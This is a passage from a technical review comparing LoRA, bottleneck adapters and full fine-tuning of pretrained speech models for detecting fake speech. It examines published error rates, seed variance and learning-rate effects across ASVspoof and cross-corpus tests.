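Wang and colleagues used XLSR-53 as the front end and a light convolutional neural network (LCNN) as the back end. The LCNN is an older baseline from the ASVspoof challenges. They trained for 50 epochs (passes through the 25,380 training clips) and picked the model that did best on the development set. The table shows their results on the evaluation set with four-second clips.

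| Method | Trained parameters in front end | Seconds per epoch | EER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen front end | 0 | 185 | 2.56% |
| Older adapter | 13.4 million | 326 | 1.86% |
| LoRA | 1.6 million | 202 | 1.30% |
| Full fine-tuning | 317 million | 434 | 1.13% |

LoRA delivered 88% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made over a frozen front end. The remaining gap of 0.17 percentage points amounts to about 13 of the 7,355 real clips and 109 of the 63,882 fakes. Each method was run only once, so a gap that small could be due to chance. The gap between LoRA and the frozen front end is over seven times as large and harder to attribute to chance.

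The adapter had eight times as many trainable parameters as LoRA but still did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that it changes too few of the model's layers. Another possible explanation is that the only learning rate they report, 0.00001, is too low for newly added parameters.

### Time and memory

LoRA reduced the number of trained parameters 198-fold, which made training 2.1 times as fast as full fine-tuning. Training for 50 epochs would take 2.8 hours with LoRA and 6.0 hours with full fine-tuning. If LoRA adapted only the query and value matrices, as the paper describes, the reduction in parameters was closer to 800-fold for the same gain in speed.

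LoRA's epochs took only 17 seconds longer than those with a frozen front end. Freezing should save far more time, since it avoids the backward pass through the transformer. Perhaps loading the audio limited the speed, or the frozen version ran a backward pass it did not need. The timings are also rough, since the paper gives both 298 and 358 seconds for LoRA on eight-second clips in batches of eight.

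Wang and colleagues ran the memory tests on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018 with 11 GB of memory. They tried batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 clips and recorded which fitted in the card's memory.

| Clip length | Largest batch, full fine-tuning | Largest batch, LoRA | Seconds per epoch, full fine-tuning | Seconds per epoch, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 16 | 32 | 97 | 42 |
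| 2 seconds | 8 | 32 | 192 | 75 |
| 4 seconds | 4 | 16 | 434 | 170 |
| 8 seconds | 2 | 8 | 936 | 358 |

At the two longer clip lengths, LoRA fitted four times as many clips in a batch as full fine-tuning. At the shorter lengths, LoRA reached the largest batch tested, so its limit may be higher. When each method uses its largest batch, full fine-tuning takes 2.3 to 2.6 times as long. The paper's text gives lower limits for four-second clips, with LoRA stopping at eight clips and full fine-tuning failing at four, but the measured times at larger batches contradict those limits.

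A laboratory can simulate a large batch by adding up the gradients from several small ones, so full fine-tuning is possible even on this card, though slow. On a data-centre GPU with 80 GB, both methods can use far larger batches.

Clip length affected accuracy much more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning did. With LoRA, the EER was 10.27% on one-second clips, 5.09% on two-second clips, 1.30% on four-second clips and 1.18% on eight-second clips. Someone whose GPU has little memory could use the memory LoRA saves for longer clips. LoRA with eight-second clips was nearly as accurate as full fine-tuning with four-second clips, and each epoch still took less time. The paper gives no error rate for full fine-tuning on eight-second clips, so it is unclear whether LoRA would come as close to full fine-tuning at that length.

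### Rank and placement

Wang and colleagues write that they chose rank 2 for their main comparison, but the 1.30% EER and 1.6 million parameters are for rank 4. At rank 2 the EER was 2.20%, nearly double that of full fine-tuning and not much better than that of a frozen front end. Ranks 8 and 16 gave 1.72% and 1.51%. The claim that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning depends on the best of four ranks, and the only scores reported for choosing among them come from the evaluation set.

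Their results count against their suggestion that the higher ranks did worse because more parameters led to overfitting. Rank 16 beat rank 8 in all seven placements they tried, and full fine-tuning, with about 200 times as many trained parameters, had the lowest error.

Rank 4 also came first in all seven placements, but this may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper reports only one run per setting. If those runs shared a random seed, the seven rank-4 models may have started from similar random matrices and benefited from the same luck.

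Rank 4 does not stand out in a larger set of tests. In their paper on meta-learned LoRA, Laakkonen and colleagues combined XLSR-53 with AASIST and tried LoRA on every combination of the query, key, value and output matrices, at three ranks. The 45 results range from 0.17%, for rank 16 on the query, key and value matrices, to 1.31%, for rank 8 on the query matrices alone. The results are easier to interpret when averaged by the number of matrices adapted in each transformer block.

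| Matrices adapted per block | Mean EER, rank 4 | Mean EER, rank 8 | Mean EER, rank 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.92% | 1.01% | 0.69% |
| Two | 0.54% | 0.58% | 0.44% |
| Three | 0.47% | 0.41% | 0.31% |
| All four | 0.36% | 0.38% | 0.27% |

Adapting more matrices helped at every rank. Raising the rank from 4 to 8 made no consistent difference, but rank 16 did somewhat better. Rank 4 on all four matrices had about half the error of rank 16 on a single matrix, although both train the same number of LoRA parameters. This suggests that it is better to spread a fixed number of parameters over more matrices than to use them for a higher rank.

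The value matrix seems to matter most. Among the combinations of three matrices, the one without it was the worst at every rank. Wang and colleagues also found that adapting only the value matrix beat adapting only the query or only the key matrix at all four ranks they tested, though sometimes by very little. In the companion paper on mixtures of LoRA experts, Laakkonen and colleagues found that the query and key matrices of one trained model had changed much only in the last layers, whereas the value and output matrices had changed throughout. Query and key matrices control which moments of a recording the model relates to each other, and value and output matrices control what information passes between them. Detection may therefore depend more on changing what information is passed than on changing which moments are related.

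These results do not identify a best setting. When Laakkonen and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA on all four matrices with five random seeds, the EER on this test ranged from 0.33% to 0.65%. Many of the differences between individual placement results are no larger than that spread. The lowest EER, 0.17%, is below the 0.28% they measured for full fine-tuning, but the difference is about eight real clips, and 0.17% is the best of 45 attempts, while full fine-tuning had only one. Their 12 mixtures of LoRA experts scored between 0.26% and 0.71% on the same test, with no clear relation to size.

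Researchers knew about this problem before LoRA reached the field. In *A Comparative Study on Recent Neural Spoofing Countermeasures for Synthetic Speech Detection*, Wang and Yamagishi (2021) trained several older detectors repeatedly on ASVspoof 2019 LA. They found that differences between runs of one model could be more statistically significant than differences between models, and they recommended repeated runs for further work on the dataset. The problem also appears in *Collapse, Not Invariance*, where Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on ASVspoof 5 with two objectives so similar that they treat one as a near-copy of the other. With the first seed, the near-copy's error rate, averaged over five test sets, was 12% lower than the other objective's. With the second seed, it was the highest of all 24 models in that part of the study.

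### Training only some layers

Training only some of the transformer blocks is a compromise between freezing the front end and fine-tuning all of it. *Experimental Study* tested this with AASIST and XLS-R (1B), a larger model from the same family as the usual front end, with 48 blocks and 965 million parameters. It varied how many blocks to keep, counting from the input, and how many of those to freeze. AASIST received the output of the last block kept.

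The best of the 44 combinations kept 12 blocks, froze the first nine and trained the other three. Its EER was 0.22%, against 0.77% for training all 12 and 2.37% for keeping and training all 48. The three trained blocks hold about 60 million parameters, roughly 50 times as many as Laakkonen and colleagues train with rank-4 LoRA and AASIST, so the method is not very light by parameter count. But the backward pass goes through only those three blocks, and the finished detector is smaller and faster to run because it has a quarter of the original's blocks. LoRA cannot make the detector smaller or faster. The same approach worked on XLSR-53, where the best version kept 12 of the 24 blocks and trained nine of them.

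The individual error rates are not very reliable. With all 48 blocks in place, freezing the first three gave an EER of 5.75%, freezing six gave 0.65% and freezing nine gave 2.83%. Chance variation between single runs is a likelier cause of these swings than any property of the model. The difference between smaller and larger detectors is more reliable. When the detector kept 12, 15 or 18 blocks and trained at least some of them, 12 of the 15 combinations had an EER below 1.5%. When it kept 33 or 48, 14 of 15 were above 2%. The upper blocks of this model apparently made detection worse, at least with this training recipe.

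Freezing every block was disastrous. Those versions had error rates between 17.8% and 42.8%, while AASIST with its own small front end manages 0.83%.

### Why the studies disagree

That last result is very different from the 2.56% that Wang and colleagues measured with a frozen front end. Results for the other methods also disagree, as two further studies on ASVspoof 2019 LA show. *KanAdapter* tested its own method, a bottleneck adapter with trainable activation functions, alongside ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection*, Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026) trained frozen and fully fine-tuned detectors with three seeds each, but did not use LoRA. They also gave the frozen versions hand-designed spectral features.

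| Study | Front end and back end | Frozen front end | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | XLSR-53, LCNN | 2.56% | 1.30% | 1.13% |
| Laakkonen and colleagues | XLSR-53, AASIST | 0.36% | 0.39% to 0.61% | 0.28% |
| *KanAdapter* | XLS-R (0.3B), Conformer | not tested | 2.77% | 0.27% |
| *Experimental Study* | XLS-R (1B), AASIST | 41.09% | not tested | 2.37% |
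| Hurt and colleagues, mean of three seeds | XLSR-53, AASIST | 15.08% | not tested | 2.54% |

Error rates for full fine-tuning alone range from 0.27% to 2.54%, a wider spread than the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in most of these comparisons. Part of this spread may come from the back end. With the front end and its settings held fixed, *Experimental Study* measured 1.02% with LCNN and 0.22% with AASIST, so the choice of back end could explain much of the difference between Wang's results and Laakkonen's.

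The frozen results are harder to reconcile. Hurt and Laakkonen both put AASIST behind a frozen XLSR-53 and trained on the same clips, yet Hurt's error rate is about 40 times Laakkonen's. Hurt and colleagues attribute their high figures to training on this one dataset without added noise, but Laakkonen and colleagues describe no added noise either. The discrepancy matters because the frozen error rate is the baseline for judging whether LoRA helps. LoRA halved the frozen front end's error in Wang's tests, but in Laakkonen's, with ordinary training, it did slightly worse than the frozen front end at all four ranks.

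LoRA did worst in *KanAdapter*, with ten times the error of full fine-tuning. Two bottleneck adapters came much closer to full fine-tuning, with errors of 0.53% for AdaptFormer, an existing design, and 0.34% for KanAdapter. The paper attributes LoRA's result to limited capacity, since a low-rank linear change cannot model complex patterns. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Laakkonen and colleagues reached 0.41% while training 1.23 million parameters, and the LoRA version in *KanAdapter* trained 9 million. The experiment gave every lighter method the same inner width of 128 and kept the default training settings of existing software, so a poorly suited learning rate is at least as likely a cause. *Adaptive Mixture of Low-Rank Experts for Robust Audio Spoofing Detection* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on five specialised detectors, and three of them did better with LoRA,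 which trained only 1.13% as many parameters.

The repeated runs by Hurt and colleagues show that a single run can be unreliable. Full fine-tuning reached 0.85% with its best seed but averaged 2.54%. With a different back end, a frozen XLSR-53 gave 10.40%, 14.03% or 40.95%, depending only on the random starting weights. They also froze XEUS, a newer speech model pretrained on more than a million hours of audio in 4,057 languages. It averaged 2.12% and varied little between seeds, so on this test it matched a fully fine-tuned XLSR-53 while training fewer than 400,000 parameters. As they point out, freezing XEUS does not reduce the resources needed to run the detector, because the model has 577 million parameters.

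More seeds would make these comparisons fairer, but the number of real clips in the test set would still limit their precision. A detector with an EER of 0.3% rejects about 22 of the 7,355 real clips, and sampling chance alone could easily shift that count by five. That shift equals 0.07 percentage points, nearly the whole difference between Laakkonen's frozen and fully fine-tuned detectors.

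## Cross-corpus tests: does the lighter method handle unseen attacks better?

A common worry about full fine-tuning is that it fits a detector too closely to the attacks in its training data. Tests on other datasets check this more directly than tests on the training corpus. Three studies trained detectors on ASVspoof 2019 LA and tested them on In-The-Wild, the collection of celebrity and politician clips. LoRA had a lower error rate than full fine-tuning in one study and a higher error rate in the other two. Two of the studies also introduced adapters designed for speech. Both adapters did better than LoRA, and one did better than full fine-tuning on most tests.

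### Three comparisons on the same datasets

The table gives equal error rates on In-The-Wild and on ASVspoof 2021 DF, which has compressed audio and more than 100 attacks. The ranges in the first column cover four LoRA ranks.

| | Laakkonen and colleagues | El Kheir and colleagues | *KanAdapter* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front end | XLSR-53 | XLSR-53 | XLS-R (0.3B) |
| Back end | AASIST | AASIST | Conformer |
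| Changes to the training audio | none described | noise, reverberation, masking | defaults of public code |
| Runs behind each figure | one | three | not reported |
| In-The-Wild, full fine-tuning | 14.03% | 9.43% | 8.34% |
| In-The-Wild, LoRA | 10.69% to 13.56% | 13.15% | 10.94% |
| 2021 DF, full fine-tuning | 5.29% | 2.60% | 4.26% |
| 2021 DF, LoRA | 3.85% to 5.02% | 4.33% | 6.09% |

LoRA's error rate on In-The-Wild was similar in all three studies, between 10.7% and 13.6%, while full fine-tuning's ranged from 8.3% to 14.0%. The studies' results therefore differ mainly in how well full fine-tuning worked.

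Noise added during training may explain part of this. Laakkonen's fully fine-tuned detector had an error rate of 5.84% on the transmitted speech of ASVspoof 2021 LA, compared with 1.21% for the fully fine-tuned detector in *KanAdapter*. Tak and colleagues reached 0.82% by adding noise in training. Laakkonen's detector apparently performed poorly on transmitted audio, and the same weakness would hurt it on In-The-Wild, where recording quality varies.

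Laakkonen's LoRA detectors scored between 5.32% and 10.50% on the transmitted audio, no better overall than full fine-tuning. This counts against the idea that LoRA protects a detector from overfitting to clean studio sound. It is also unclear whether LoRA's advantage disappears once the training audio includes noise. Settling both questions would require training both methods with and without added noise and keeping everything else the same, which none of the three studies did.

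### LoRA at four ranks

Laakkonen and colleagues tested on more datasets than the other two studies. These are their results for ordinary training, which pools all six training attacks and minimises the average loss.

| Method | 2019 LA | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | FakeAVCeleb | In-The-Wild | ASVspoof 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.28% | 5.84% | 5.29% | 7.98% | 14.03% | 23.88% | 9.55% |
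| Frozen front end | 0.36% | 4.29% | 7.97% | 4.84% | 19.41% | 17.14% | 9.00% |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 0.54% | 8.27% | 3.85% | 14.81% | 13.56% | 27.97% | 11.50% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.41% | 10.50% | 4.37% | 9.17% | 10.69% | 25.97% | 10.18% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.61% | 5.50% | 5.02% | 3.97% | 13.15% | 21.05% | 8.22% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.39% | 5.32% | 5.02% | 6.22% | 12.38% | 20.38% | 8.29% |

Two of these figures differ from the original table. The table lists an average of 8.55% for full fine-tuning, but the six entries average 9.55%. It also lists 4.33% for rank 8 on the 2021 DF set, while the group's companion paper on mixtures of LoRA experts lists 5.02%, which fits the printed average of 8.22%.

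Because of the first error, the paper describes the frozen front end as weaker on average than full fine-tuning, although its own entries show the reverse. Laakkonen and colleagues also use the 8.55% figure in the companion paper, as the baseline for their headline improvement. A later abstract gives a third figure, 8.84%, so the group may have retrained the baseline.

The individual datasets are more informative than even the corrected averages, because ASVspoof 5 accounts for 42% of full fine-tuning's total. LoRA beat full fine-tuning at every rank on In-The-Wild and the 2021 DF set, and lost at every rank on the training corpus. On the other three datasets, LoRA won at ranks 8 and 16 and lost at ranks 2 and 4. If LoRA generalised better because it trains fewer parameters, the lowest ranks should have done best on unfamiliar data, but on those three datasets they did worse than the higher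 ranks.

### How much the random seed matters

The next table compares the best and worst of Laakkonen and colleagues' five rank-8 LoRA runs with their single full fine-tuning run. The averages cover the four datasets shown and ASVspoof 2019 LA.

| | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | In-The-Wild | FakeAVCeleb | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, best seed | 5.46% | 4.27% | 7.24% | 1.24% | 3.7% |
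| LoRA, worst seed | 10.79% | 5.51% | 13.66% | 11.16% | 8.3% |
| LoRA, mean of five seeds | 6.78% | 4.50% | 10.22% | 5.38% | 5.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, one run | 5.84% | 5.29% | 14.03% | 7.98% | 6.7% |

The best and worst seeds had almost identical error rates on the training corpus, 0.33% and 0.35%, but on FakeAVCeleb one had nine times the error rate of the other. A developer with only ASVspoof 2019 data could not tell which detector to keep.

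LoRA does better in these repeated runs. Its mean on In-The-Wild is almost four points below full fine-tuning, and even its worst seed does slightly better. On ASVspoof 5, the companion paper reports a mean of 16.17% over five seeds, well below the 21.05% of the single LoRA run and the 23.88% of full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning had only one run, which may have been unlucky.

The seed study also gives a rough way to judge the other two comparisons. LoRA's standard deviation on In-The-Wild was 2.31 percentage points. If full fine-tuning varies as much, the difference between an average of $n_1$ runs of one method and $n_2$ runs of the other has a standard deviation of

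$$2.31\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

| Study | Gap on In-The-Wild | Runs of full fine-tuning and LoRA | Standard deviation of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laakkonen and colleagues | 3.8 points, LoRA better | 1 and 5 | 2.5 points |
| El Kheir and colleagues | 3.7 points, LoRA worse | 3 and 3 | 1.9 points |
| *KanAdapter* | 2.6 points, LoRA worse | 1 and 1, if it used single runs | 3.3 points |

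By this estimate, the gap in *KanAdapter* could easily be chance. El Kheir's gap is nearly two standard deviations, which makes it the strongest of the three but not decisive. The estimate is crude because it applies the spread of one laboratory's results to other training recipes, and nobody has published the spread of full fine-tuning on this test. Still, it means the three studies may not contradict each other.

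Laakkonen and colleagues write that LoRA needs a different training objective, meta-learning, to improve much on the baseline against unseen attacks. In a later paper from the same group, *How Meta-Learning Shapes LoRA Adapter Geometry in Speech Deepfake Detection*, Kukanov, Laakkonen and Hautamäki (2026) attribute the gain to that objective and not to the size of the adapter.

### MultiConvAdapter

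El Kheir and colleagues argue that LoRA and ordinary bottleneck adapters are not suited to detecting fake speech, which contains both brief glitches and distortions that develop over a longer stretch. Their MultiConvAdapter is designed to detect both. They place one after the attention step in each of the 24 transformer blocks.

1. A projection reduces each vector from 1,024 numbers to 64.
2. The adapter splits the 64 numbers into four groups of 16 and runs a different convolution along each group. A convolution replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours in time. The four convolutions cover 3, 7, 15 and 23 time steps, or about 60, 140, 300 and 460 milliseconds.
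3. The adapter joins the groups again, and a further convolution, three steps long, combines what the four found. A brief glitch can therefore count for more when it coincides with a longer distortion.
4. A second projection expands each vector back to 1,024 numbers.

The two projections contain 24 × 2 × 1,024 × 64 = 3,145,728 parameters, the same number as rank-16 LoRA on the four attention matrices. The convolutions bring the total to 3.17 million. The comparison with LoRA therefore keeps the number of parameters almost constant and varies how the detector uses them.

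The results below are means of three runs. The detectors in the first four columns were trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, and those in the ASVspoof 5 column were trained on ASVspoof 5. The MLAAD test uses the English part of that dataset, with fakes from recent open-source systems and an equal number of real clips.

| Method | Trained parameters in front end | 2019 LA | 2021 DF | MLAAD | In-The-Wild | ASVspoof 5 | Average |
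| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 317 million | 0.35% | 2.60% | 15.86% | 9.43% | 7.12% | 7.07% |
| Frozen front end | 0 | 1.52% | 7.02% | 17.03% | 29.70% | 11.69% | 13.39% |
| Prompt tuning | 0.03 million | 1.79% | 5.90% | 20.97% | 24.71% | 11.50% | 12.97% |
| Bias-only tuning | 0.28 million | 0.79% | 3.06% | 18.53% | 13.64% | 11.37% | 9.48% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 3.15 million | 0.61% | 4.33% | 16.85% | 13.15% | 7.22% | 8.43% |
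| Bottleneck adapters | 6.44 million | 0.58% | 2.88% | 15.57% | 10.55% | 6.42% | 7.20% |
| ConvAdapter | 6.70 million | 0.67% | 2.23% | 16.70% | 9.81% | 6.13% | 7.11% |
| IBA-CBA-Adapter | 50 million | 0.42% | 2.07% | 15.86% | 8.47% | 6.52% | 6.67% |
| MultiConvAdapter, lengths 3, 7, 15, 23 | 3.17 million | 0.56% | 1.89% | 13.23% | 7.92% | 5.97% | 5.91% |
| MultiConvAdapter, lengths 7, 15, 23, 31 | 3.17 million | 0.27% | 1.75% | 17.31% | 8.29% | 6.41% | 6.81% |

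MultiConvAdapter with convolutions of lengths 3, 7, 15 and 23 beat full fine-tuning on all three cross-corpus sets but lost to it on the training corpus, as one would expect if full fine-tuning overfits. The earlier ConvAdapter and IBA-CBA-Adapter each use convolutions of a single length. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on every test set. Bias-only tuning, with a tenth of LoRA's parameters, nearly matched LoRA on In-The-Wild and beat it on the 2021 DF set.

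The size of MultiConvAdapter's advantage is less certain. El Kheir and colleagues tried 11 sets of convolution lengths, and their published comparison of the sets uses the test data. The 5.91% average is the best of the 11. The mean over all 11 is 6.83%, which is a better guide to what a developer could expect after choosing the lengths without seeing the test results. With that mean, the improvement over full fine-tuning shrinks from 16% to about 3%.

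The advantage also depends on the dataset. On In-The-Wild and the 2021 DF set, 10 of the 11 versions beat full fine-tuning. On MLAAD, 10 of the 11 lost to it, with error rates between 16.05% and 18.19%. The only exception was the version in the table, at 13.23%. Without MLAAD, two convolutions of lengths 15 and 23 do as well as the four, so the case for using four lengths depends on that one MLAAD result.

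Tests with other front ends and back ends provide better evidence for the design. El Kheir and colleagues tested MultiConvAdapter with WavLM and HuBERT, another pretrained speech model, and with two newer back ends in place of AASIST. Each cell lists the result for full fine-tuning first and MultiConvAdapter second.

| Front end and back end | In-The-Wild | 2021 DF | MLAAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
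| XLSR-53, AASIST | 9.43%, 7.92% | 2.60%, 1.89% | 15.86%, 13.23% |
| HuBERT, AASIST | 20.72%, 16.61% | 5.28%, 5.62% | 24.72%, 22.24% |
| WavLM, AASIST | 18.18%, 14.81% | 3.76%, 2.80% | 15.88%, 13.82% |
| XLSR-53, BiCrossMamba-ST | 10.35%, 8.22% | 2.22%, 1.82% | 12.73%, 10.58% |
| XLSR-53, Nes2Net | 10.95%, 7.15% | 3.41%, 2.15% | 11.40%, 11.40% |

The adapter won 13 of these 15 comparisons, tied one and lost one. It improved the MLAAD result in three of the four new combinations, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the 13.23%. This is the best published evidence that a light method can beat full fine-tuning on unfamiliar data, but it covers only one specialised adapter, and the paper has no such tests for LoRA.

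The MLAAD results also suggest that the choice of adaptation method matters little against recent synthesisers. Fully fine-tuning the front end instead of freezing it cut the error from 29.70% to 9.43% on In-The-Wild, but only from 17.03% to 15.86% on MLAAD. Changing the back end from AASIST to Nes2Net, still with full fine-tuning, made a larger difference on MLAAD, lowering the error to 11.40%.

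### KanAdapter

A neural network needs a nonlinear function between its layers to represent a curved relationship. In most adapters this function is fixed. AdaptFormer, for example, uses one that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. *KanAdapter* proposes learning the function during training, on the grounds that this makes better use of a small adapter's parameters. The idea comes from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which states that sums and compositions of one-variable functions can represent any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region.

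The function is a ratio of two polynomials:

$$F(x) = \frac{a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_5x^5}{1 + |b_1x + \dots + b_4x^4|}$$

Training changes the shape of the curve by adjusting the coefficients *a* and *b*. The denominator is always at least 1, which rules out division by zero. Each group of features shares one set of coefficients, so the functions add few parameters.

The adapter runs alongside the frozen feed-forward step in each transformer block. It reduces each vector to 128 numbers, applies the learned functions, expands the result back to 1,024 numbers, scales it down and adds it to the block's normal output. The second projection starts at zero, like LoRA's matrix *B*. The paper reports 17 million trained parameters. The projections in all the blocks together account for only about 6.3 million, and the paper does not break down the rest.

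As in El Kheir's study, the ASVspoof 5 column comes from detectors that trained on ASVspoof 5.

| Method | Trained parameters | 2019 LA | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | In-The-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 319 million | 0.27% | 1.21% | 4.26% | 8.34% | 15.38% |
| LoRA | 9 million | 2.77% | 5.72% | 6.09% | 10.94% | 24.65% |
| AdaptFormer | 15 million | 0.53% | 4.93% | 6.51% | 10.21% | 19.55% |
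| KanAdapter | 17 million | 0.34% | 1.32% | 5.93% | 7.96% | 18.40% |

KanAdapter beat the other two light methods on every dataset. It beat full fine-tuning only on In-The-Wild, by 0.38 points, which is much smaller than the variation between seeds in Laakkonen's experiments. The KanAdapter paper infers from this result that restricting the adaptation helps the detector generalise, but one small difference is weak evidence for that. On the 2021 DF set, which is also cross-corpus, full fine-tuning was 1.67 points better.

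Results with other front ends don't support the inference either. The paper compared the two methods with WavLM and two smaller speech models on both 2021 sets, and full fine-tuning did better in all six comparisons. With WavLM the gap on the DF set was small, 11.25% for full fine-tuning and 11.76% for the lighter method. But El Kheir's fully fine-tuned WavLM detector scored 3.76% on that set, so both of the paper's WavLM detectors probably performed well below what the model can achieve.

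The number of trained parameters does not determine the error rate in the paper's tests on ASVspoof 5. Reducing the adapter's inner width from 512 to 128, which leaves fewer parameters to train, lowered the error from 22.18% to 18.40%, though it rose slightly at 64. But full fine-tuning, which trains far more parameters than any of these versions, had an error of only 15.38%.

It is also unclear how much the learned functions contribute. KanAdapter's first projection starts from weights taken from the pretrained model's feed-forward layers, and this alone could help. The paper doesn't describe a version with the same starting weights but a fixed function in place of the learned ones. It acknowledges that its evidence for the benefit of the learned functions comes only from error rates, and that it didn't examine what they do inside the model.

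### The ASVspoof 5 results

The ASVspoof 5 columns in the last two studies do not measure cross-corpus performance, because those detectors trained on part of the same dataset. The baselines also differ too much to compare the two studies. Full fine-tuning had an error rate of 7.12% in El Kheir and colleagues' study and 15.38% in *KanAdapter*. Firc and colleagues, who also trained on ASVspoof 5, reached 4.49% with XLS-R and AASIST. Laakkonen's rank-8 LoRA detectors averaged 16.17% without training on any ASVspoof 5 clips, almost the same as *KanAdapter*'s fully fine-tuned detector, which had trained on them.

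The training recipe in *KanAdapter* is probably why its fully fine-tuned baseline had an error rate as high as 15.38%. In the paper's sequential training experiment, the same model reached 8.60% when it trained on ASVspoof 2019 before ASVspoof 5. We can therefore learn little from KanAdapter's 18.40% about how it would compare with a well-trained baseline. El Kheir's baseline is more credible, and there LoRA came within 0.1 points of full fine-tuning, while MultiConvAdapter beat full fine-tuning by 1.15 points.

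### Whether LoRA needs a higher learning rate

El Kheir and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 0.00001, which was also the peak rate in Laakkonen and colleagues' schedule. The same rate changes the model by different amounts in full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient adaptation, so using it for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

In its first steps, Adam moves each trained parameter by about the learning rate η. With full fine-tuning, each entry of a weight matrix *W* therefore moves by about η. LoRA's matrix *B* starts at zero, so early training changes *W* mainly by moving *B*:

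$$\Delta W_{ij} = s\sum_{k=1}^{r} \Delta B_{ik}\,A_{kj}$$

Here *s* is LoRA's multiplier and each $\Delta B_{ik}$ is about +η or −η. Suppose the rank is 16 and the random entries of *A* have a typical size of 1/32, a common choice for matrices of width 1,024. The 16 terms partly cancel, so their sum is typically √16 × η/32, or η/8. With a multiplier of 2, each entry of *W* changes by about η/4, a quarter as much as in full fine-tuning. If the code also divides the multiplier by the rank, the change falls to η/64. Laakkonen's paper does not specify whether the group's code did this. Kukanov and colleagues, who analysed the group's trained detectors, write the merged change as α times the product of the matrices, with α equal to 2, which suggests that the code did not divide by the rank.

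Smaller steps need not matter if training lasts long enough. El Kheir's 50 epochs in batches of 14 come to about 90,000 steps, which gives LoRA plenty of time to catch up. The error rates are still compatible with too little training. In both studies where LoRA had a higher error rate than full fine-tuning on In-The-Wild, it also had a higher one on the training corpus, at 0.61% against 0.35% in El Kheir's study and 2.77% against 0.27% in *KanAdapter*. A properly trained detector that generalises badly should still do well on familiar data, so these results don't show whether LoRA generalised poorly or was poorly trained.

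There is little direct evidence on learning rates, and it does not clearly favour higher ones. *Interpretable All-Type Audio Deepfake Detection with Audio LLMs via Frequency-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several rates with LoRA on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a language model that accepts audio. The best was 0.00001, the rate El Kheir used, and much larger rates reduced accuracy. A rank of 64 generally did better than a rank of 8, but the effect of rank is hard to isolate because α also differed, at 16 for rank 64 and 32 for rank 8. If the software divided α by the rank, as is usual, the multiplier was 0.25 at rank 64 and 4 at rank 8. The model is also about ten times the size of wav2vec 2.0 and works quite differently, and the tests measured accuracy only on familiar data.

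None of the three cross-corpus studies reports trying a range of learning rates for each method. Where LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, the cause may therefore be a poorly chosen learning rate as much as any limit of the method.

### A stronger frozen baseline

Frozen front ends did badly on In-The-Wild in the comparisons above, with error rates of 19.41% and 29.70%. The usual detector uses only the output of the final transformer block, so these figures probably understate what a frozen model can do and overstate the benefit of adapting it.

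Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026), in *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, instead combined the outputs of four blocks of a frozen XLS-R (0.3B) and trained a classifier with 1.34 million parameters on ASVspoof 2019 LA. Its error on In-The-Wild was 4.94%, lower than any full fine-tuning, LoRA or adapter result in the three studies. The error also varied much less between seeds, with a spread of 0.32 points compared with 2.31 for Laakkonen's LoRA.

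Beheshti and colleagues chose the blocks by training a simple classifier on each block's output and ranking the blocks by average accuracy on six test sets, one of which was In-The-Wild. The 4.94% is therefore somewhat optimistic as an estimate for unseen data. But the choice of blocks cannot explain the whole difference. They report a 28% reduction from an earlier detector that used every layer of the frozen model, which puts that detector at about 6.9%. They also cite work by Serrano and colleagues in which the sixth block alone gave 5.6%, although that was also the best block on test data.

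If the middle blocks of the pretrained model already contain the information needed to detect fake speech, LoRA and full fine-tuning may help partly by carrying that information to the final block, where AASIST is attached. To test this, one could attach AASIST to the middle blocks instead and compare full fine-tuning, LoRA and a frozen front end again, with several seeds for each.

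## Experiments that change the training objective, the data or the number of adapters

LoRA alone did not reliably beat full fine-tuning on unfamiliar data, but several detectors that add something to it have much lower error rates. The additions include a training objective that simulates unseen attacks, several LoRA modules in each layer, and further pretraining on fake speech. These additions should matter little if the detectors generalise well because they train few parameters. If the additions themselves lower the error rates, they should also help a fully fine-tuned model, but few of the experiments test this.

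### Rehearsing unseen attacks

Ordinary training on pooled attacks lets a detector learn each attack's traces separately, which may not help with a new attack. Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG) favours weight updates that also help with attacks other than the ones used to compute them. Laakkonen and colleagues combined MLDG with LoRA, treating the six training attacks of ASVspoof 2019 LA as six domains and dividing the real clips among them.

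1. The program takes a small batch of clips from each domain. It randomly assigns some domains to a "meta-train" group and the rest to a "meta-test" group.
2. It computes the loss *F* on the meta-train group and takes a trial step on a copy of the trainable parameters θ, giving $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla F(\theta)$.
3. It measures the loss *G* on the meta-test group with the trial parameters θ′ and computes the gradient there.
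4. It discards the copy and updates the original parameters with both gradients:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\big(\nabla F(\theta) + \beta\,\nabla G(\theta')\big)$$

Here γ is the learning rate, and β sets how much the meta-test loss counts.

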